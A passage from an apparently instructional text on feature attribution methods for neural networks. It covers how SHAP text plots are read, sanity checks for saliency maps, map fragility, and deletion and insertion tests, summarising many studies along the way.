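4. Call the disagreement substantive only if it remains after these checks.

A map is wrong when it contradicts something known about the network. The Grad-CAM maps that highlighted the unusable strip are wrong if read as showing what the classifier used. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) created more such cases by setting a network's weights by hand. The network counted pixels of certain colours, so they knew which pixels mattered and in which direction. Attribution methods still disagreed. Deep SHAP found the right pixels but gave some of them positive attributions and others negative ones, even when the pixels were close together and similar in colour. A method that passes this kind of test may still fail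 on a trained network.

Nobody has such knowledge about the network in Molnar's greyhound example, which gave the label "greyhound" a probability of 35 percent. Grad-CAM highlights only the book area, but it could do so even if the book had no effect on the prediction. As in the example with two cells, a filter could respond to the book while its gradients were large only around the dog. A HiResCAM map would not show for certain whether the book had an effect, because HiResCAM's guarantee covers only networks with one fully connected layer, and this network, VGG-16, has three. A more direct test would be to replace the book with plain background and see whether the probability of "greyhound" changes.

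## How is a coloured text read, and what do text-mining studies learn from it?

SHAP's text plot has a bar above the coloured text. The bar is the better place to start, because it shows how the pieces of text add up. In SHAP's plot of the Mel Brooks review, the red pieces add 12.15 to the score and the blue pieces subtract 6.35, which cancels more than half of the red total and leaves the score 5.80 above its base value.

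### One review, piece by piece

The review opens by calling the film "easily the most underrated" in Brooks's work. All three pieces of this praise are faintly blue (−0.17, −0.36 and −0.18). Some complaints follow, also in blue, and then comes the clause that does most to raise the score:

| Piece | Attribution |
|---|---|
| But | +2.49 |
| still, | +1.32 |
| this film | −0.68 |
| is | +0.48 |
| very | +0.08 |
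| lovable | +2.39 |

These six pieces add up to 6.08, more than the whole difference between the base value and the output.

Later, in "society is truly impressive", the word "is" gets +1.68 and "truly" gets almost zero. Most readers would expect the reverse. Hiding "is" breaks the grammar of the clause, which may affect the model's output, but we can't confirm this from the plot.

Some whole sentences have a single colour because the software never split them. "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either." gets +0.98 as one piece of 13 tokens, so the plot doesn't show what "crap" contributes. Each piece's number is the total for all its tokens. The two words "This is" and a 27-token aside about *Citizen Kane* and *Titanic* both get −0.167, but the average per token is about −0.08 for the first and −0.006 for the second.

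A second review of the same film scores −4.13, or less than 2 percent positive, although it praises Brooks's observant side. Its bluest pieces are "Stinks" (−2.17), "I found" (−2.11) and "Life" (−1.71). *Life Stinks* is the film's title, so the model may be treating the title as the reviewer's opinion. Changing the title and rerunning the model would check this, but the documentation doesn't include this test.

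### Pieces of words and groups of words

BERT-family models split uncommon words into smaller tokens, and a plot may colour the parts of one word differently. Suppose a model splits "unmissable" into "un" and "missable", with attributions of −0.7 and +0.9. Adding them gives the word +0.2 and preserves completeness. Taking the larger number gives +0.9, a much deeper red. Ghosh (2025), in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, adds the parts, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum.

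Adding up a word's parts requires knowing where the word begins. Ghosh's software sometimes fused words, as in "tuesdayquoting", so Ghosh wrote rules to separate them. One rule splits the text after common endings such as "day" if the next letters could start a new word, so it might also split "daylight".

Turkish suffixes can express negation, which is a reason to colour the parts of a word separately. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) colours stems and suffixes individually on a shared colour scale and finds strong attributions for negating suffixes. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model combines the meanings of the parts, but the evidence is a few example plots.

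Groups of words cause the opposite problem. Besides leaving some passages unsplit, the software draws a group as one piece when its words' separate effects are tiny compared with their interaction (the default threshold in SHAP's plotting function is 1 percent). Researchers who later need a number for each word usually divide the group's value equally. *LitGene*, a study of a language model for genes, warns that unimportant words can then gain importance from the words they are grouped with.

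*Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay* avoids the division by ranking whole phrases, which it takes directly from the tree that SHAP uses to split the text. But SHAP builds this tree from neighbouring tokens, so the splits may not fall between phrases. In one of SHAP's film and television reviews, a split falls in the middle of "I'm".

### Colour scales and translations

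As with image plots, colours may not be comparable from one text plot to the next. SHAP uses one colour scale for reviews drawn together, but a review drawn alone has its own scale, so the strongest piece of a third review, "is also" at +1.60, could look as red as "But" at +2.49. Setting the same maximum for separate plots makes their colours comparable.

For a model that writes text, each output token needs its own set of attributions. SHAP's example is a model that translates an English sentence about a family picture into Spanish. The sentence has 21 tokens and the translation has 20, so there are 420 attributions. The plot shows the two texts side by side. Clicking on a Spanish token colours the English tokens by their effect on it, and clicking on an English token shows its effect on each Spanish one. All the attributions share one colour scale, so the English sentence looks pale when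 the selected Spanish token has only weak attributions. The grouping of English words can also change from one Spanish token to the next. For long generated answers, the set of attributions soon becomes unmanageable.

### From one text to a whole collection

Text miners usually want to know which words matter across thousands of documents. They collect every attribution for each word and reduce them to one number, and the ranking depends on how they do it. Here are three invented words:

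| Word | Attributions | Sum of sizes | Largest size | Average with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.05 in 200 places | 10 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| but | +1 in four places, −1 in four | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| dreadful | −1.5 and −1.9 | 3.4 | 1.9 | −1.7 |

The sum puts "a" first and "dreadful" last, and the maximum reverses the order. With signs included, "but" appears to have no effect. In SHAP's documentation, "a" also ranks high by the sum, partly because it is so common. With the maximum, a single odd sentence can put a word at the top.

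Passages that SHAP leaves undivided also affect these rankings. Each token in such a passage gets an equal share of the passage's value, so "crap" in the film review gets 0.98 / 13, or about +0.08, the same as "Fisher" and "either", and would enter the ranking as a mildly positive word.

Many researchers exclude rare words, which can change the ranking too. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* collected 80,901 attributions from 200 medical studies. They covered 6,369 different tokens, but only 1,073 occurred at least 10 times and 87 at least 100 times. Among the more frequent tokens, SHAP and integrated gradients both gave high ranks to words about study design, such as "cohort" and "randomly". When rare tokens were included, years and medical topics also appeared at the top of the list.

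Removing common words such as "and" also makes a ranking look better. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a model to predict from 467 hospital discharge summaries whether a patient with kidney stones had a long stay. They counted the ten words that LIME ranked highest in each of 20 summaries. Underscores, numbers and words like "no" and "Your" were prominent. The filtered list contained "pain", "blood" and "ureteral". It is more plausible, but it may be less faithful if the model uses the underscores and numbers. A list of single words also breaks up terms such as "chronic kidney disease".

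When Miok and colleagues deleted the highlighted words one at a time, the model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two and changed little after the first three or four. A list of ten highlighted words can therefore make a prediction seem to depend on more words than it does.

### Charts with unreadable words

Rankings often appear as bar charts labelled with words. Until recently, these labels were often unreadable in languages written from right to left. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, made SHAP and LIME charts for classifiers of hateful and offensive posts in four languages. The attributions were correct, but both packages rely on the plotting library Matplotlib, which drew the letters in the wrong order. In Arabic, Persian and Urdu, it also failed to join letters that should be connected.

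Zia and Malik drew 200 words in each language as chart labels and had text-recognition software read them back. They then calculated the character error rate, which is the number of single-character corrections needed to recover the word divided by its length. They repeated the test with a common workaround that reshapes and reorders the letters before plotting:

| Language | Matplotlib 3.10.8 | 3.10.8 with workaround | Matplotlib 3.11.0 | 3.11.0 with workaround |
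|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 |

Matplotlib 3.11.0, released in June 2026, fixed most of the problem by ordering and joining the letters itself. But it also reorders text that the workaround has already reordered, which makes previously readable charts unreadable without any error message. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition software, since it made about as many on correctly drawn reference labels.

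Zia and Malik's package, SHAP-RTL, works with both versions. It draws the labels as images, which screen readers can't read, and the bars still run from left to right. Zia and Malik have not yet tested whether native speakers understand the charts better. The eight kinds of chart they examined did not include SHAP's coloured text plot, which is a web page. The browser arranges the letters in that plot, so these error rates don't apply to it.

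### Phishing, abuse and biased news

Text-mining studies often use highlighted words to suggest what a classifier has learned. Changing those words and rerunning the classifier is a direct way to check, but many studies don't do this.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three small open language models to separate spam and phishing from legitimate email. They combined office emails from the early 2000s, a varied collection of spam and ordinary messages, and phishing data from around 2020. On new emails from the same sources, Gemma 2 9B had an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.84 for a Mistral model and 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B.

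Bobe and colleagues then used SHAP to examine Gemma's mistakes. In one case, the model labelled a computer-security newsletter legitimate, although it was marked as spam in the dataset. "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the output towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". They concluded that the model equates a formal, professional style with legitimacy.

They did not test this by rewriting a phishing email in a formal style or a legitimate one in a casual style. In a separate analysis, they added single features, such as a generic greeting or a suspicious link, to a legitimate email, but they studied attention patterns rather than the final label. The model may not have misclassified the newsletter, because the newsletter's own label could be wrong. Bobe and colleagues found obvious scams labelled "legitimate" in their data. The plots are also hard to check because the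 paper's text and captions are inconsistent about whether positive attributions point towards spam.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) examines why a RoBERTa model that detects toxic comments on news sites makes errors. The model was right on 94 percent of 4,000 test comments, but only 316 of them were toxic, so always answering "not toxic" would have been right on 92 percent. The model found 196 of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged 118 others. For one wrongly flagged comment, a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton and the "deplorable masses", SHAP concentrated the attribution on a few words. Dhara and Sheth concluded that the model relies too heavily on single trigger words. They based this on reading example plots and did not replace the suspected triggers to see whether the label changed.

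They also found that integrated gradients spread its attributions more widely than SHAP, and considered it better at capturing context. However, their SHAP plots show comments that the model classified as toxic, while their integrated gradients table covers a comment classified as non-toxic, so some of the difference may come from the comments rather than the methods.

Ghosh compared two classifiers that look for biased language in news sentences. Both gave high attributions to loaded words such as "dubious" and "antisemitic". One wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of the neutral sentences and the other 5.7 percent. In the classifier with more false alarms, the average attribution was larger in wrongly flagged sentences than in correctly flagged ones, which Ghosh considers a misalignment. But attributions explain the model's output whether or not it is correct, so a confident mistake should have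 strong attributions. The word "illegal" raised the bias score in both wrongly and correctly flagged sentences, and Ghosh suggests that context made the difference. Testing this would require putting the word into different sentences, which the study did not do.

### Studies that changed the words

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used notes from 1,956 spine operations to predict which patients would go home the next day. SHAP gave high attributions to "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Such words may record a decision that staff have already made, rather than the patient's condition. Cho and colleagues masked these and similar words in the training notes, retrained the model and tested it on unchanged notes.

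The new model was slightly worse at ranking patients. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random next-day discharge above a random longer stay, fell from 0.88 to 0.85. It also found only 57 percent of the next-day discharges, down from 68 percent. But its probabilities became more accurate, with the average squared error falling from 0.093 to 0.071.

These results are consistent with the model relying less on the masked words. But Cho and colleagues did not train a comparison model with random words masked, so masking any words might have had a similar effect. They also masked only words on a list of discharge terms they had prepared in advance, so the procedure could confirm a suspicion about those terms but would not have removed an unexpected cue.

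In *Behind the [MASK]*, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026) tested word highlights on a model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a drawing of a cookie theft. The model was right in 83 percent of its decisions about 48 test transcripts. The researchers ranked words by integrated gradients, using only words that occurred at least 10 times and in at least five transcripts on average. The words that pointed most strongly towards dementia included "reach", "out", "something" and "cookies", which mostly reflect the drawing or ordinary conversation. SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same direction for only 11 of the 20 top words.

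Masking the 5 percent of tokens with the highest attributions lowered the predicted probability of dementia by only 0.008, and masking the top half raised it by 0.032. Restoring those tokens should have raised the probability but lowered it by 0.092. With an ordinary BERT classifier on the same transcripts, restoring the top half raised the probability by 0.122. The highlights were therefore poor evidence about the first model and better evidence about the second, although masking half a transcript creates an out-of-distribution input. A doctor could not have noticed this difference from the coloured words alone.

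### Learned masks instead of scattered words

Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, also object that token attribution plots are hard to interpret, because important tokens are often scattered through a text and many small attributions can outweigh one large one. They propose training a second network, the Explainer, to produce a mask that highlights continuous passages.

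The mask gives each token a number between 0 and 1. The software multiplies the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the classifier, by this number. A low value weakens the token without replacing it with another. The training has four goals:

- The classifier should still give the right answer with the mask applied.
- It should become as uncertain as possible with the mask inverted.
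- The mask should leave only a limited part of the input visible.
- Neighbouring tokens should have similar mask values.

For the last goal, the training penalises the average difference between neighbours, (1/Z) Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁|, where Z is the number of tokens and mᵢ is the mask value of token i. With six tokens, the scattered mask 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 5/6, while 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 has a penalty of 1/6.

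Despite the paper's title, Berman and colleagues tested the method only on DNA. Their classifier assigns sequences of about 250 tokens to 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera. Its accuracy, averaged over the classes at each level, was as follows:

| Input | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| With mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
| With inverted mask | 46.7% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
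| With mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |

The masks give higher values to useful parts of the sequence, but they are not very selective, since 67 percent of the mask values were above 0.5. The large drop after rounding shows that the classifier still used information from tokens with low mask values, so it would be wrong to read the faint tokens as irrelevant.

The Explainer could also have passed information to the classifier through the pattern of the mask, a risk that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in classifiers that see only selected words. To check for this, Berman and colleagues extracted the visible stretches and classified each one separately. Genus accuracy was 36.3 percent for the visible stretches and 9.6 percent for the hidden ones, so the visible ones contained useful information of their own.

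Training the Explainer took nearly 16 hours, but it then produced masks for 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME took about 26 seconds per sequence for each level of classification. The masks are also easier to read, with about three visible stretches per sequence. But the penalty for differences between neighbours makes long stretches more likely, whether or not the classifier relies on them. In the film review, six tokens stand between "But" and "lovable", and a smooth mask would tend to highlight those too.

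Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, train the classifier itself to label a prompt safe or unsafe and to mark the words that justify the label. It learns which words to mark from lists produced by GPT-4o-mini, another language model. To filter out explanations that merely agree with the question, they ask GPT-4o-mini why a prompt is safe and then why the same prompt is unsafe, and use its word lists only if it rejects the false premise. The lists still show the words GPT-4o-mini picks out, and the smaller classifier may rely on different ones. Islam and Surdeanu report that the marked words passed a separate faithfulness test.

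## Does the map change when the model changes, and only then?

A map can be faithful only if it depends on the model. If erasing everything a network has learned leaves its map of a photograph unchanged, the map never showed what the network had learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One scrambles the network's weights, and the other scrambles the labels it learns from.

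### Random weights

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the output layer back to the input layer. After each step, Adebayo and colleagues drew a new map of the same image and compared it with the original map. They randomized Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). In a second version, they randomized a single layer at a time and left the others intact, with similar results.

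Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, and so did maps from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In the maps of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps. The ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions also stayed similar. When the ranking included the signs, however, its correlation with the original map's ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

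The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a model adds up weighted pixels, and four pixels have values 0, 0, 1 and 1. With weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 and a black baseline, integrated gradients gives 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.4. With random weights it might give 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.9. The black pixels get zero both times, so a white digit on a black background always produces a digit-shaped patch. A plot that shows only the size of each attribution hides the changes in sign. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients replied that their method passes the test if the signs are kept, according to *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022).

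### Shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the digit and clothing pictures, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7. A network can't learn a general rule from such data, but it can memorize the pictures. They trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of its training pictures, though it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

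Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps also changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily accept them as sensible. Integrated gradients and gradient times input again kept the digit's outline while the signs of their attributions changed. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a map looks the same for a network trained on those diagnoses as for one trained on the real ones, it can't explain how the real diagnosis relates to the scan.

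### The edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, using no model and no training data. When Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with attribution maps for Inception v3, some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. An edge drawing of a bird has most of its lines on the bird, so it looks like a plausible explanation for the label "junco" even though it contains no information about any network.

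Adebayo and colleagues also showed how a network with random weights can produce edges in a gradient map. Their example network slides a single 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel feeds nine ReLUs, each through a different filter weight, and the gradient at that pixel is the sum of the weights for the ReLUs that are active. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, different ReLUs are active and the gradient changes. The outline therefore appears for almost any filter, trained or not. They suggest only tentatively that the same happens in deeper networks.

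### Does the result depend on the task?

A digit is the only object in an MNIST picture. A random network may respond to it simply because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps in this case say little about the method. They designed tasks in which a trained network has to look somewhere that a random one has no reason to prefer:

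- In half of the pictures, they deleted the bottom half of the digit, and the network had to tell damaged digits from intact ones.
- They added a rectangle, a hollow circle or nothing to each digit. One network had to name the digit and another the added shape, and both reached 99 percent accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label depended only on the photograph from the first of two groups of classes, here the espresso.

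Guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks. In the first, its maps for intact digits clearly differed between the trained and random networks. In the second, it highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other. In the third, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random network and for a network not yet trained on the pairs.

These results show that guided backpropagation's maps can depend on what the model has learned. The original problem remains, though, because its map of an ordinary photograph of one object can still look the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld tested only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, and their evidence is mostly example maps. Because both methods passed, they conclude that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

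How much the maps change depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) randomized three models that draw a box around each object in a photograph and name it. They scored by eye how much the maps changed, using 15 detections for each combination of model and method. Guided backpropagation scored 7 for EfficientDet-D0, 5 for SSD and 1 for Faster R-CNN. Guided backpropagation differs from plain gradients only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods give the same maps for that model. A pass there therefore doesn't support using guided backpropagation on networks with ReLUs.

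### Text and the input multiplier

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured how much of the surviving outline comes from multiplying by the input. They ran integrated gradients on Inception v3 with and without this final multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random once the top few layers were randomized, and their structural similarity to the original maps was little more than half as high as with it.

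For a BERT classifier of film reviews, the median similarity between the new and original attributions was near zero either way. A token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of the numbers in its embedding. Unlike pixels, those numbers form no outline that the attributions could preserve, and the positive and negative parts of the sum tend to cancel. A highlighted sentence is therefore less likely than a highlighted photograph to look the same when the model changes.

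Kokhlikyan and colleagues also tested DeepLIFT SHAP, an implementation of Deep SHAP, on images. Without the multiplier, its maps responded to randomization, as did the maps of every other method they tried that doesn't modify the gradient calculation. But removing the multiplier also removes completeness. They advise comparing maps with and without the multiplier, which shows how much of a pattern comes from the photograph itself.

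Some researchers have instead modified methods to make them pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients for all classes, not just the chosen one, and sets irrelevant pixels to zero. With this change, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both pass. Removal methods can pass too. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that maps made by learning which regions to hide grew less similar to the originals as more layers were randomized.

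### Noise can pass the test

Measuring how much a map has changed is harder than it looks. Many studies use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. Part of its formula, for patches A and B, is

(2 × covariance of A and B + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where C is a small constant. If both patches are independent random noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the score, which in this test counts as the best possible result. Binder and colleagues point out that a method that coloured pixels at random would therefore do extremely well. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which helps to explain their good scores.

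Randomizing from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and these layers still determine much of the output. Suppose a randomized unit receives signals from two equally large groups of units, one ten times as active as the other. A theorem in the same paper implies that the weaker group has only about a 3 percent chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. So a region that strongly activates the lower layers will usually still contribute strongly, whatever the random weights above them.

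Many networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful map should then change only slightly, so it would score poorly on the randomization test. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than gradient methods on this test but clearly better when they covered the highlighted regions and measured the effect on the output. They recommend using randomization only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank methods that do respond.

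Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. The first averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, which removes some of the noise. The scores of gradient methods became much worse, while those of guided backpropagation barely changed. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 for one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 for another.

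The second repair randomizes the whole network at once and compares how disorderly the map is before and after:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Here, a map has high entropy when its attributions are spread evenly over many different values. A method that produced random noise would have the same entropy for the trained network and the random one, so it would score about zero and noise would no longer get the best score. The score assumes that a random network should have a more disorderly map. Hedström and colleagues compared ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best.

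### The tests in 2026

Researchers still use the tests, but the results can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a vision transformer with a built-in map. After full randomization, this map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, where 1 means the same pattern. But the ranking of the patches had partly reversed, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9 percent, about what chance would produce. Cosine similarity is misleading for maps whose values are all positive and fairly even. For example, two patches with attributions of 4 and 5 have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the same patches with 5 and 4. Integrated gradients changed most by cosine similarity, with a value of 0.628.

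*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a disagreement in the other direction. After the last three layers of a VGG16 network were randomized, maps from a variant of LRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, so the order of the pixels had hardly changed, but their structural similarity was only about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out structural similarity because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and compares maps after randomizing all layers. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) relies on example maps, which change visibly but don't measure the size of the change.

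*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds a test that shuffles the image's pixels, instead of scrambling the network, and checks that the map changes. An edge detector would pass this test because its output depends entirely on the image, so the test is useful only alongside one that changes the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the 2018 tests as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand.

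### Maps that move when the prediction doesn't

A map can also change too easily. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that two similar images with the same prediction can have very different maps. For 1,000 small photographs, they compared the direction of image change that alters the map fastest with the direction that alters the prediction score fastest. The two tended to be at right angles, so moving the image in the first direction has little effect on the score. They conclude that people should use maps with caution, not that maps are meaningless.

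Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found that even a change with no effect on the model can alter a map. They added a constant to the input, a common step when preparing data. For example, if one model computes 2x, an input of 0.5 gives an output of 1. A second model computes 2x − 2 to offset a constant of 1 added to every input, so it receives 1.5 and also outputs 1. The gradient is 2 in both models, but gradient times input is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

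Kindermans and colleagues call the missing property input invariance, which requires a map to respond to a change in the input only as the model does. Integrated gradients has this property in the example if its baseline moves with the input, from 0 to 1. If the baseline stays at 0, the attributions are again 1 and 3. Checking the sum wouldn't reveal the problem, because the second model's base value is −2 and completeness therefore holds in both cases.

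Small changes to the image have a different explanation, which Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, trace to the shape of the function that the network computes. A gradient is a slope, and curvature is how quickly the slope changes. Take a model with one input:

f(x) = x + 0.001 × sin(1000x)

The function's graph is almost a straight line, with tiny ripples. At x = 0 the slope is 2. At x = 0.00314 the slope is 0, although the output has risen by only 0.00314. A gradient map would show a strong effect at the first point and none at the second. The slope can change by at most the greatest curvature times the distance moved, which here is 1000 × 0.00314, or about 3.1. Dombrowski and colleagues derive a similar upper limit for networks. An image has thousands of pixels, so there are many directions in which the output stays nearly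 constant while the slopes change.

ReLUs make this worse because their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest replacing them with Softplus, a rounded version:

softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^(βx)) / β

Its curvature is at most β/4, so a smaller β gives steadier maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the same replacement also made attributions better at predicting how the output responds to small changes in the input. But the smoother network differs slightly from the original, so its map may leave out sharp responses that the original has.

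A gradient map that changes abruptly is correct in one sense, because the slope is different at the new point. But the slope at one point shouldn't be treated as a description of what the model relies on in the photograph. The curvature argument doesn't directly apply to Shapley estimates made by hiding regions, because these compare outputs and don't use a slope.

Stability alone isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image models. On transformers in which every patch can attend to every other, Grad-CAM and a close relative were not very robust to small input changes. Attention rollout gave consistently stable maps, but they located the object poorly. Rollout could run on only one of the eight models, and its map doesn't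 depend on which class it is supposed to explain, which removes one reason for the map to change.

A model's maker can also make its maps misleading, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows theoretically.

### Equally accurate models with different maps

Two models can make the same predictions from different inputs. In an example by Janzing and colleagues, inputs A and B are always equal in the data, and one model outputs A while another outputs B. If a developer retrains the first model and gets the second, independent replacement moves all the credit from A to B, although the predictions on the data don't change.

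Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of inputs can avoid this when inputs are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. They consider three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one input above another whenever the first has the larger attribution in the model.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that the training might produce.
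- Complete: the ranking decides every pair, without ties. This is unrelated to whether attributions add up to the output.

Suppose a complete ranking puts A above B. Since the ranking is stable, it also puts A above B for the model that outputs B. But B has the larger attribution in that model, so the ranking is not faithful. If the ranking puts B above A instead, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

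The theorem assumes only that, for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that ranks the first higher and another that ranks the second higher. Caraker and colleagues call this the Rashomon property and derive it from symmetry. If exchanging two inputs leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, and the type of model treats them the same way, then exchanging their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the two attributions swapped. The argument fails if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training method favours certain inputs.

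This symmetry doesn't hold for the pixels of a photograph in a convolutional network, where a pixel's position determines how the filters combine it with its neighbours. The theorem also concerns rankings based on average attributions over many cases, mainly for tabular data, not the colours in a single plot. Its closest counterpart in text mining is a ranking of words across a collection, where two words that nearly always occur together could swap ranks after retraining.

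Caraker and colleagues measured how often retrained models disagree about which of two measurements matters more, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements per case. Their flip rate is the share of model pairs that disagree. Two measurements of cell nuclei, one of perimeter and one of area, had a correlation of 0.98. In boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees, their flip rate was 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 percent, because one measurement was clearly more important than the other.

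The flip rate was above 10 percent for 37 percent of the 435 pairs of measurements in boosted trees and for 87 percent in small neural networks. Some of the disagreement among the trees came from using different training and test cases for each model. Using the same cases every time lowered the share of pairs above 10 percent from 37 to 23 percent. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP explains little of the disagreement among the neural networks. When the calculation was repeated 20 times on one network with different reference cases, only 11 percent of the pairs were unstable, and using more reference cases lowered this to 4 percent.

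They solve this by giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models, ideally 25 or more, and averages the sizes of each input's SHAP values across them. Interchangeable inputs then get about equal scores and are ranked as tied. In simulated data with correlations of 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the flip rate from 18.7 to 3.7 percent.

Real data can require more models. For the perimeter and area of the nuclei, the flip rate was 45 percent with one model, 30 percent with 25, and zero with 50. The zero is probably an artifact, because the study had only 50 models and every average over all 50 is the same. Under the paper's formula, reducing this pair's flip rate to 5 percent would take about 120 models.

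An attribution plot is supposed to explain one model, but an average over many retrained models describes what a training procedure tends to produce. If a company uses the model that outputs A, the average would give A and B equal credit, although changing B has no effect on that model. For debugging a model in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own SHAP values, with a warning that the order of correlated inputs may change after retraining.

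## Does removing the highlighted parts change the prediction?

If a map is faithful, hiding the parts with the highest attributions should change the output more than hiding other parts. Several widely used tests check this. They don't require human judgement about which parts should matter, but they do require a replacement for the hidden parts, and the choice of replacement has caused most of the problems with these tests.

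### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced the two best-known tests for images in *RISE*. They objected to grading maps by their overlap with the object, because if a classifier uses the road to recognise cars, a map that correctly highlights the road would score badly.

The deletion test hides pixels in order of attribution, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The probability should fall quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a large area is good. Both areas lie between 0 and 1.

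Suppose a picture has four superpixels, and two maps rank them differently:

| Superpixels hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

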